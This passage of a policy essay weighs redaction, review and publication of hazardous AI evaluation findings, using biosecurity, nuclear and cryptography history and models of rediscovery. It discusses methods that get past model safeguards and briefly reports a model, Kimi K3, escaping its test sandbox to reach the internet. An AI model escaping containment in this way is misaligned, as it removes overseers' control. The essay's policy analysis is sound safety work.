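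The policy prohibits purely computational research only if it involves foreign countries or institutions that the government considers a concern. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make a dangerous agent designed on a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that an interagency group will monitor the combination of AI and biology. The private laboratory's test would fall outside the policy because its volunteers never handled anything dangerous.

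### The AI industry's version

AI companies have written their own rules for publishing dangerous biology results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, held discussions with experts and published the outcome in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the contents of a safety test by who should see them:

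| Tier | Contents | Who sees them |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | The research question and general field; the broad method; who took part; the models tested; example tasks; how the testers analysed the data; main findings; full results on public benchmarks; limitations | Everyone |
| 2. Trusted networks | Complete descriptions of how an attack might happen; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results; some details of how testers enhanced the model | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers and outside facilitators |
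| 3. Private | Specific weaknesses in a model; training data; private test sets | Those who must fix or guard against the problem, such as the developer and, "when appropriate", government agencies |

The tiers are deliberately cautious, so information should move to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that wider access won't help attackers or draw their attention to a promising idea. Many entries can also change tier depending on the result. For instance, a main finding should normally be public, but perhaps not if it confirms a new biological threat or reveals an exploitable weakness.

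Companies that report a dangerous result may keep most of the details private and publish only an overall level of risk. Some experts wanted more openness when a company claims that its model can't do something dangerous, since such a result reveals no danger and outsiders need the evidence to check it. For example, if the laboratory had stopped after the invented pilot and reported the model safe, but published exactly how the volunteers used it, another laboratory could have spotted the weak method.

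The tiers have no review panel and no right of appeal. In practice, whoever ran the test decides where each item belongs, and that may be the company selling the model. The state can receive information in the second and third tiers but cannot approve or block publication. By contrast, the government convened the bird flu board, its members had not done the research it reviewed, and it published its votes and reasons.

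The Forum advises against drawing undue attention to models that are especially good at producing harmful information and have poor safeguards. There is a security reason for this advice, but it also serves the commercial interests of a company with such a model. The Forum's brief partly corrects for this by allowing testers to name a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help. But it also advises against naming a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risks. A company with a faulty model already on sale could therefore cite the brief to support either naming the model or withholding its name.

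### Why supporters think review is the best compromise

Redaction lets each reader have the part of a finding they need. A legislator needs to know that a danger exists and how big it is, another laboratory needs the method, and the company needs to know about the flaw. In the bird flu case, the most important public message was that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and a paper could have reported this without listing the mutations.

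The argument for publishing findings without the dangerous detail is stronger for some AI tests than it was for bird flu research. Health officials can't watch for a mutation without knowing which one it is, so much of the benefit of publishing the bird flu findings lay in the dangerous detail. A school choosing software needs to know only that the safety filter fails and whether the company has fixed it, not how it fails.

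Expert reviewers can also judge a particular document, which a classification guide can't do. They might find, for example, that a success rate is safe to publish but a footnote is not. Talking to authors can change reviewers' views. The bird flu board reached its second decision after Fouchier and Kawaoka supplied data missing from their first manuscripts. Reviewers can also withhold part of a paper until a company has fixed its product.

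Redaction by agreement also avoids most of the constitutional problems that a secrecy law would face, because authors who accept advice have not suffered a prior restraint. But authors can refuse, and the arrangement then provides no way to stop publication. It works best where researchers want something from their reviewers, such as grants, access to models or publication in a respected journal.

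### A summary can point the way

The board noted that both bird flu studies used well-known techniques. Learning that these methods had worked was therefore useful to a competent virologist, even without the list of mutations. The board expected other laboratories to consider similar experiments.

Removing the dangerous detail may offer less protection in AI than in virology. A virologist who hears that an experiment worked still needs animals, a high-containment laboratory and skilled staff to repeat it, while someone who hears that a chatbot's safeguards can fail may need only an account and time to keep trying.

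Suppose there are 20 broad kinds of elicitation method, only one works, and each takes a week to try. An attacker who tries them in random order will need ten and a half weeks on average, but only one week if a published summary names the right kind. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers might safely publish general principles of how they enhanced a model, such as giving it tools. Under these assumptions, a phrase that general would remove about 90 per cent of the attacker's work if it named the right kind. It would save other safety laboratories just as much work, so reviewers can't decide whether to remove a phrase by asking whether it is useful.

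Reviewers could keep removing phrases that hint at the dangerous detail, but each cut makes the paper harder for outsiders to check. Readers of a paper with no method have to trust the reviewers and the company. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether the reported danger was real, and a company could dismiss a damaging result on the same grounds.

### Somebody has to decide who is trusted

The board wanted to share sensitive details with people around the world who had a "legitimate need to know". The 2024 guidance mentions systems in which people apply for access, and the Forum mentions "trusted members of the research community". Neither gives rules for deciding who qualifies. The Forum suggests itself as one network for sharing private test sets, which would put an association of AI companies in charge of access to some of the evidence about their products.

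Vetting would have to be extremely good to work. Suppose 500 people ask for an elicitation method and five of them would misuse it. A process that stops four of the five, and wrongly refuses one in ten of the honest applicants, turns away about 50 honest researchers. It still gives the method to one person who would misuse it, and that person may be able to cause serious harm.

The groups that most need the detail may also be the hardest to trust. In 2012 they included laboratories that American officials knew relatively little about, in poorer countries where the virus was common. In AI they include developers outside the circle of main companies. Z.ai, for example, would need to know about an elicitation method before it released its next open-weight model, but few American officials would want to send a Chinese company a proven way of getting dangerous help from AI models.

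Time limits make the decision about what to remove less important. The Forum suggests that testers could share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This works better for a fault in one company's filter than for an elicitation method, which can still work after the period ends.

### What would happen to the five parts

If the dangerous substance in the invented example were biological, the Forum's tiers would apply to the laboratory's finding fairly directly.

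The faulty filter belongs in the third tier. The laboratory would tell the company and perhaps a government agency, and could publish an account of the fault after the repair, or after a year if the company did nothing.

Most of the test materials would stay private. The public report would include a general description of the trial and an example task with anything dangerous removed. Reviewers would withhold the marking scheme and the records of the successful volunteers, though trusted laboratories might receive enough of the design to run a similar trial.

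The public report would normally give the size of the effect, 31 successes against 8, because the Forum wants reports to include how the human participants performed. Publishing the pilot's 10 successes would hint at the better method, but omitting them would hide a relevant result. A reviewer who thought the hint too dangerous might allow only a general warning that early tests had underestimated the model.

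The fact that a model can be exploited would also become public, although possibly not right away. While the filter is broken, the Forum would share this fact only within trusted networks, even if the model were not named. This is stricter than the approach of the bird flu board, which in 2011 wanted the public to hear about the danger immediately. Reviewers following the board's example would announce at once that a commercial model helps untrained people with a dangerous task, and name the model once it was repaired.

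The experts the Forum consulted disagreed most about the elicitation method. Many wanted testers to disclose such methods publicly, but too few agreed to put them in the first tier. Under the compromise, the laboratory might publish how many hours its staff spent improving the method, and perhaps its general principle, and give a fuller account to other developers and government testers. An unvetted academic would know that the method existed and roughly how long it took to find, but would still have to find it independently.

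## The case for publishing unless a specific harm is shown

Under the redaction approach, nobody has to explain what harm publishing a withheld method would cause. Some people would instead let researchers publish by default and require anyone who wanted part of a finding withheld to show the specific harm that publishing it would cause. American policy on university research has rested on a similar presumption since 1985, though that policy grew out of a dispute about Soviet access to American science.

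### The Corson report

By the early 1980s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building weapons with the help of American research. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academies study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report, found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open publication. Equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade mattered more. Nobody showed the panel a documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss.

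The panel therefore recommended no restriction of any kind on an area of university research unless it involved a technology that met all four of these tests:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
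- The United States is the only source of the information, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

If government-supported research met all four criteria and would demonstrably lead to military products soon, the panel thought officials should consider classifying it. For the few cases in between, it suggested written agreements under which the author would send the manuscript to the publisher and the funding agency at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not require them. The panel also wanted the government to keep a regular count of the restrictions it imposed.

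Hazardous AI findings would easily pass the first test. Many would pass the second, and also the third if "attacker" replaced "Soviet Union". Most would probably fail the fourth, because an American tester is rarely the only possible source. Laboratories in several countries study the same commercial models, and anyone can download the Chinese ones.

The National Academies panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, because a country that restricts its scientists also slows them down. For example, the panel credited the United States' later lead in electronics and computing to Americans freely sharing information about transistors in the early 1950s.

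### The 1985 directive and its present standing

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), in September 1985. It makes it policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control, the mechanism is classification, and agencies should decide whether to classify before they award a grant. They may not restrict unclassified fundamental research except as US statutes provide.

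The directive is weaker and narrower than the position people now base on it. It doesn't require officials to prove harm, although the ordinary classification rules require them to identify or describe the expected damage. It covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it doesn't protect the private laboratory in the invented example, and its definition of fundamental research excludes the proprietary work of AI companies. Its exception for statutes also matters because export controls are based on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole.

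Deciding before the grant also suits AI testing badly, since no grant officer could have foreseen the result of the invented laboratory's main trial.

The directive has lasted more than forty years. In 2010 Ashton Carter, then a senior Pentagon official, repeated the Pentagon's earlier instruction not to restrict unclassified fundamental research (Federation of American Scientists, 2010). Pentagon guidance from August 2025 reaffirmed the policy, according to COGR (2025), an association of American research institutions. The guidance advises programme managers to avoid publication reviews of fundamental research unless a law or regulation explicitly requires them.

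The law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) calls the directive "still-current" but says its premise, that open university research is a strategic advantage, is under pressure. Most of the pressure comes from worry about China, and so far it has affected who takes part in research more than what they publish. The White House (2026) strategy for national security science and technology, issued in August, describes American research as open. It promises automated vetting of grant proposals and continuous monitoring of some funded projects, but does not list manuscript review among its research security measures.

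A change to grant rules could indirectly do more damage. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed barring the use of federal grants for collaboration with a wide range of countries. The science policy reporter Clare Zhang (2026) writes in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* that the advocacy group Stand Up for Science argued these limits would remove grant-funded work's exemption from export control, as agreeing to redactions can. If the group is right, an American academic with a federal grant could need an export licence to share some AI safety results with a foreign colleague, even if nobody had classified them.

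### Why the presumption might suit AI findings

Outsiders catch some of the mistakes that testers make. The Corson panel thought that only open review by the world's best experts could reliably catch logical errors and unsupportable interpretations. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, gives the example of an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI's own tests missed the problem, and the article suggests that outside experts might have spotted it.

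A flaw in a government evaluation is much more likely to be found if more people read it. Suppose any one qualified reader has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a subtle flaw. Ten cleared reviewers working independently would have about an 18 per cent chance of finding it, compared with more than 99 per cent for three hundred independent readers of a published report. Real readers share blind spots, so the true gap is smaller. More readers also increase the chance that one of them sees a harmful use the testers missed.

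The other practical argument is that a published warning reaches everyone who can act on it. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser in June 2026 after press reports of the halt to CAISI's publications. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces the full letter, which cites CAISI's published work on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. That work let researchers, developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Officials can't achieve this by privately telling the developer, since thousands of separate buyers have to make the decision. Budd also argued that open findings help other testers and the companies that build models.

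Budd asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible", and supported a strong role for the NSA in securing American systems. The letter argues for a presumption in favor of publishing but leaves officials free to withhold findings.

Representative Ro Khanna's August 2026 letter is narrower still, and mostly concerns CAISI's missing results on Chinese propaganda and leadership turnover at the agency. Collin Burns lost the director's job after four days in April, and a successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna treats the turnover as a danger in itself. It also weakens the case for making one office the sole keeper of the evidence, since outsiders can't make up for that office's failures if they have never seen its results.

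The letter on the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats site also describes an incident in August, after the joint British and American assessment, in which Kimi K3 escaped its sandbox during a third party's tests and reached the open internet. A sandbox is the sealed environment in which testers run a model. An outside researcher reported the escape. This is fair evidence that outsiders find important things, though the researcher needed access to the model more than they needed any government report.

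Both letters show how little legislators knew. Budd wrote about "reports" that CAISI had been told to stop publishing, and Khanna cited newspapers for most of the events in question. Members of Congress, who vote on AI laws and CAISI's budget, were learning from journalists what a federal agency had stopped telling the public, and voters had no better source. The Corson panel considered the loss of public information a harm of secrecy separate from any effect on science, because a democracy needs its public to be informed, including about science.

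### Results with and without safeguards

Advocates of openness also want developers to publish more useful results. A company can test a model without safeguards, as government testers often do, or with them, which shows what an ordinary customer can get from it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that either result alone can mislead. They work at FAR.AI, a research organisation, and draw these conclusions from the four possible combinations:

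| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | Refuses dangerous requests | Probably safe to sell, and even to release the weights |
| No dangerous ability | Often complies | Perhaps safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses dangerous requests | Perhaps safe to sell through the company's own servers, if thieves can't get the weights and users can't get round the safeguards |
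| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Not safe to release without stronger safeguards |

The researchers tested the knowledge and safeguards of four models that are now old. To estimate underlying ability, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were innocuous enough that the models rarely refused. To test the safeguards, they had a model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter labelled unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests, while o1 complied with 10 to 15 per cent. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two models equally risky. Thirty-nine requests is a small sample, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance.

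This is a weaker argument for full publication than it first appears. Bowen and colleagues want companies to send sensitive details to government institutes, which would then write public summaries. At a minimum, companies would announce whether a model had crossed a set threshold, without giving the exact score. This caution is reasonable because an attacker could use the gap between a model's results with and without safeguards to judge how much there is to gain from defeating them. But a buyer or legislator who never sees the gap can't tell whether a model is harmless or would become dangerous if somebody got past its safeguards.

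### Two dangers that researchers announced openly

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness to those in all known life. The scientists argued that immune systems, which recognise invaders partly by molecular shape, might fail to stop such a bacterium in people, animals or plants, and that its natural predators might fail too. The scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to make mirror cells, asked researchers not to build a mirror bacterium and funders not to pay for it.

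A secret version of this warning would have been nearly useless, because the scientists were trying to persuade laboratories around the world, and government channels would not have reached many of them. The long report let other biologists check the reasoning. The American ban on funding such work followed nineteen months later.

The warning did tell hostile governments that a mirror bacterium might make a terrible weapon. But the organism did not exist, and the scientists thought that making one was probably at least a decade away and would take major technical advances, so their readers had years to agree on limits. A hazardous AI finding usually concerns a model that people can already use, so an attacker may be able to exploit it in an afternoon.

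In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a message or software update is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Key strength is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength of a 128-bit scheme cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

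HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Publication rarely works better than it did here. The search had taken 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, so a hostile government with a comparable model could have found the same weakness and kept it secret until banks and software companies had adopted the scheme.

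But nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no customers. The few people who had to act could remove the problem by withdrawing the proposal, whereas nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. If the same attack had worked on a signature scheme in daily use, publishing it immediately would have endangered everyone who had not yet switched to another scheme.

### Showing harm before it happens

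A problem with the rule is that specific harm can often be proved only after publication, when it is too late, and attackers don't disclose which papers helped them. Officials may know from intelligence that a certain group is looking for the method a paper describes, but they couldn't prove it in public without revealing what they know. A strict burden of proof would then allow publication of the findings that most need withholding.

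Defenders of publication can reply that officials can show a specific harm before it occurs. The Corson panel's tests all concern future harm. An official would have to explain how the harm could happen, such as which passage an attacker would use, what new ability it would give the attacker, and why other sources don't already provide it. The official could explain this to the authors in confidence, within a fixed period like the panel's 60 days. Defenders can add that secrecy causes harm that is just as hard to prove, since nobody can identify the engineer who would have fixed a fault after reading about it. Nobody can prove that a paper is harmless either, so a rule that put the burden of proof on authors would stop nearly all publication.

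A presumption in favour of publication works well for most findings, but it fails when the possible harm is unlikely and enormous. Suppose a paper has a 1 per cent chance of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 50,000 people, and a 50 per cent chance of prompting a repair that saves 200. On average, publication causes 500 deaths and prevents 100, yet a rule that required officials to show that harm was more likely than not would still allow it. The standard of proof has to fall as the worst case gets worse, and for weapons of mass destruction a plausible route to harm might have to be enough. But an inventive official can describe a plausible route from almost any biology result, and a presumption that gives way that easily comes close to compulsory review.

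The Corson panel's evidence also concerned a slower adversary. The panel thought that Soviet weapons designers were conservative and that new science reached them slowly through a secretive system. It worried most about know-how, the practical "recipe" for making something, but believed that people learn it by working alongside experts and seldom from papers. An attacker using a chatbot faces no such institutional delay and can ask the model to explain whatever a paper leaves out. A written elicitation method may be the entire recipe. The panel's confidence in publication therefore applies well to test results but poorly to methods.

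### How the rule sorts the invented finding

The laboratory would immediately name the commercial model and announce that it helps untrained people with the dangerous task. The company would object that this sends attackers to its product while the filter is still broken. Under this rule, that objection is too general to count because it applies to every product warning. Publishing also lets the school that bought the model stop using it the same day.

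The paper would give the exact results, 31 successes in 100 compared with 8, and the pilot's 10. Readers could recalculate the confidence interval and argue about whether the volunteers resembled real attackers. The pilot figure is a hint that a better method exists, but it does not show a specific harm.

The laboratory would also publish most of the test design, including how it recruited people and analysed the results. It would withhold the marking scheme and the successful volunteers' records, because both contain correct instructions for a dangerous step, and publishing those is about as specific as a harm can be.

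Disclosure of the faulty filter would follow the custom for software flaws, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days. It is easy to show the harm of publishing sooner and the date on which the delay should end. The company could not extend the deadline by failing to fix the filter.

People who hold this position would probably disagree with one another about publishing the elicitation method. The laboratory's own data are evidence against publishing it, since volunteers' success rate tripled once they had learned it. A strict advocate could answer that the trial covered only a single step and that other laboratories need the method too. A more cautious advocate would accept the increase as a specific harm, publish everything else, and give the method to any laboratory that asked and could show it was running its own tests.

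## Whether secrecy keeps a dangerous finding from people who would misuse it

Keeping a dangerous method secret is useful only if the flaw it exploits is likely to be fixed before someone hostile finds the method independently. Other people are testing the same AI models, and some of them are criminals.

### The odds of rediscovery

If a group would make a finding at a constant rate of *r* per year, the chance that it has not made it after *T* years is exp(−rT). If *n* groups work independently at that rate, these chances multiply, so the chance that none of them has made the finding is exp(−nrT).

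For example, if ten groups each need five years on average, their combined rate is two discoveries a year. The first column below uses those figures, and the others vary them. All the inputs are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often groups rediscover hazardous AI findings.

| Time since the first discovery | Ten groups, five years each | Two groups, five years each | Fifty groups, five years each |
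|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 85% | 97% | 44% |
| 90 days | 61% | 91% | 8% |
| One year | 14% | 67% | Under 0.1% |

The last column also applies to ten groups that need only one year each, perhaps because AI agents do most of the searching. Under the first column's assumptions, the 30 days of early access that Executive Order 14409 allows would be fairly safe, but a year of secrecy would probably fail.

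Repair times vary too. If repairs happen at an average rate of *m* per year and each of *n* other groups finds the fault at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that the fault is repaired before anyone else finds it is m/(m + nr). With ten groups and r = 0.2, that chance is 86 per cent if repair takes 30 days on average, and one in three if it takes a year.

Real groups read the same papers and often test the same model, so their searches aren't independent, and ten groups that think alike may search no better than two. But a new model or tool can also put a finding within everyone's reach in the same week, and the first discovery is a sign that this may have just happened. A laboratory that has found something new should therefore probably assume a higher *r* than past experience suggests. Publishing only the fact that the finding exists also raises *r*, because other groups then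 know there is something to find.

A thief can get the finding without doing the research. If thieves would steal the secret once a year on average, the combined rate in the first column rises from two to three a year, and the chance of keeping the secret for a year falls from 14 to 5 per cent. Someone who steals a dangerous method is also more likely to want to use it than a laboratory that finds it by chance.

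### Graphite and the German bomb project

Physicists withheld their graphite measurements in 1940 because graphite can serve as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons in a nuclear reactor without absorbing many of them. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, and the only other practical choice was heavy water, which was very scarce.

In *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history, Weart describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries in early 1939 to withhold results on whether splitting uranium atoms released more neutrons. Leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not, and published in March and April. Its papers prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Szilard's own group in New York had made the same discovery within weeks of the French.

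The second attempt at secrecy went better. In spring 1940 Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked them not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to agree. German scientists then measured graphite themselves, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons for a reactor, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Mark and Scher cite the episode in arguing for the classification of AI research.

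*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this story using the German project's own reports. In one of them, Werner Heisenberg predicted that pure carbon's absorption would be 3 millibarns (a unit for the likelihood of a nuclear reaction). Anderson and Fermi's secret measurement was also 3.0 millibarns, though Park and colleagues think it resulted from errors in their method. So the Germans already had the number, but only as a prediction.

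In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity and calculated a neutron absorption cross-section of about 7.5 millibarns for the carbon in it. He didn't know that the graphite also contained roughly seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported the boron in April. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it accepted that Bothe's sample had been impure but considered it practically impossible to make anything purer. Germany was also desperately short of coke, which it needed for both graphite and steel.

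The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. The graphite they tested at first was barely good enough. They succeeded after physicists learned in the winter of 1941–42 that a Pennsylvania company had been using unusually pure petroleum coke, and after the government gave the physicists' orders priority over all other production.

If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from a published figure in 1940 what Hanle told them in 1941, and they still couldn't have acted on it. A defender of the older account could reply that an earlier warning would have left more time to look for purer graphite, and a Siemens manager told Heisenberg after the war that the firm could have supplied a small quantity in 1940. But a reactor needed hundreds of tons. The secrecy probably did no harm and may have helped a little.

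Another paper that Szilard kept out of print may have been more important. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton predicted that neutrons in a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, whose atoms would also split. Turner hadn't realised that this was the easiest route to a bomb, but agreed to delay publication when Szilard asked. But secrecy is hard to keep when researchers don't know that their work is part of a secret. Within weeks, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they hadn't seen its connection with fission.

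Around the beginning of June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed that a committee of scientists review papers on fission before journals printed them. Protests over the Berkeley paper helped settle the argument in favour of secrecy, and the voluntary committee soon controlled nearly all fission publication in the country. A lack of publications can also reveal secret work. Two Soviet physicists reported a fission discovery in an American journal in June 1940, and the lack of any American response helped convince Soviet scientists that the United States had a large secret project.

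### Spies, postdocs and a student

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, had guards, censors and security checks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one.

Soviet scientists would probably have built an atomic bomb without the spy Klaus Fuchs, but more slowly. The Franck Report, written by a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in June 1945, warned that Russian physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American work "within a few years". Historians often credit the spies with saving the Soviet project a year or two. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, so even on the high estimate, American secrecy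 would have delayed a determined state by about six years if nobody had stolen anything.

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, later tested how much about bomb design was still secret. In spring 1964 it asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only published sources. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, has published the surviving records.

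The laboratory gave the pair computing support but no classified information. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that facial expressions would not reveal anything. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left the next year. They chose to design a plutonium bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem than the simpler uranium type. The laboratory had expected the work to last a year, but it took about three years and roughly three person-years of effort. It ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test.

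James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told the designers afterwards that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. A State Department notice from the time also called the design workable, but it is weak evidence because it was only an invitation to a briefing. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, warned against relying on the experiment because the government had blacked out most of the technical evaluation. In the readable parts, two Livermore experts criticized the designers' confidence in the size of the explosion as unwarranted.

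The experiment is better evidence that the design was never the main obstacle. Its report estimated that producing the plutonium for a small arsenal would require a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, plus several hundred staff and $10 million a year to run them. The designers also had an advantage over the wartime scientists, because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

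John Aristotle Phillips, the Princeton student whom Zhang and Henderson compare with an AI model, repeated the exercise alone in 1976. He used declassified reports and telephoned contractors and chemical companies under false pretences. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who supervised the paper, gave it an A but later wrote that the sketch was too rough for anyone to ask meaningfully whether the bomb would explode. Dyson was frightened instead by how quickly an undergraduate had gathered the information.

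According to other accounts, Dyson took the paper out of circulation and officials never seized it, which contradicts Zhang and Henderson's statement that the government classified it. In February 1977 someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design, and Phillips went to the FBI. Collecting public facts evidently had some value to a buyer, as the government argued two years later in *The Progressive* case.

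### A secret that outsiders found again

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed that two people could exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical ways to do it in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret, but researchers outside the agency later discovered the same methods independently.

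Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in the United States, published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. Three researchers at MIT announced a method like Cocks's, now called RSA, the next year. These methods later protected much of the internet's traffic. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) reports that GCHQ disclosed its earlier work only in December 1997. The US Defense Department's biography *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes that Diffie and Hellman hadn't known of it.

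The three British discoveries stayed secret for about six, four and two years. The average of four years implies that outsiders together made such discoveries once every four years, an eighth of the rate in the ten-group example. At that rate, a secret has a 78 per cent chance of lasting a year. This is a rough figure from three closely related discoveries. It is also biased towards cases where secrecy failed, because outsiders never hear about a secret that nobody has rediscovered and no agency has released.

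Few academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, and they had little equipment. Many more people study the weaknesses of AI models today, and they can use other AI models to help.

### Knowledge or materials

The GCHQ case is probably the best comparison for an AI finding about hacking. An attacker who learns how to make a model write exploits needs a computer and some money, but nothing as scarce as plutonium. Frank, the Livermore designer, mocked the postwar belief that the secret of the bomb could fit on "a few pieces of paper", because building a bomb took skills that people learn on the job. The instructions for getting a chatbot to write exploits, however, might well fit on one page.

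Biology falls between hacking and nuclear weapons. An attacker needs a laboratory and biological materials, but these are much easier to get than enriched uranium. Practical skill has been another barrier, and a large part of the skill needed to repeat a published experiment is troubleshooting. UK AISI reports that AI models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and at working out why an experiment has failed. A published method may therefore be more useful to an amateur than it was in 2012, when the bird flu board made its decision. However, the tests measured the models' advice, and it is harder to know how often amateurs could carry it out.

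Some capability tests are much easier to repeat than others. Anyone can run a public hacking benchmark on an open-weight model, and several outside groups have tested Chinese models within weeks of release. Repeating the invented laboratory's trial would mean recruiting and supervising 200 volunteers. But an attacker needs the improved method to work only once and doesn't have to prove that it works on 31 people in 100, so the difficulty of repeating the trial does little to prevent misuse.

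Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's work on the subject, includes an October 2026 experiment with security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, and a victim had to click only once. For software like this, the dangerous period starts when the fix is published. A company can repair a chatbot's filter on its own servers without showing anyone the change, so the invented laboratory's faulty filter is much better suited to secrecy than a flaw in a browser.

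### How far behind the open-weight models are

Outsiders can't directly repeat a finding about a model that its developer hasn't released. They may be able to once an open-weight model reaches the same ability, and then everyone who wants to can try at the same time, on a copy that no company is monitoring. The formula assumes a steady rate, so it fits this case badly. The time that open-weight models take to catch up is a better guide, and several groups have estimated it.

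| Source | Date of estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Overall ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The British estimate of the gap was 6 to 10 months in earlier internal tests, so the gap seemed to be closing. By July, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February on short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. Epoch's later estimate, for GLM-5.3, is at the upper end of the British range. The trend isn't clear, partly because American companies' own models improved sharply in April.

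The measured gap also depends on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested in July that the American lead might have collapsed, because Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models. Six days later, the American and British institutes found Kimi K3 well behind the best models at hacking. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's overall estimate of four months, the gap would be nearer to eight.

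Based on the estimates together, keeping quiet about what an unreleased model can do probably delays misuse by four to eight months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the British institute's concern that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, and adds that the open models cost much less to run. The gap is also an average over many abilities, so an open-weight model might match the leaders sooner on the task that a particular finding concerns.

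### When secrecy buys useful time

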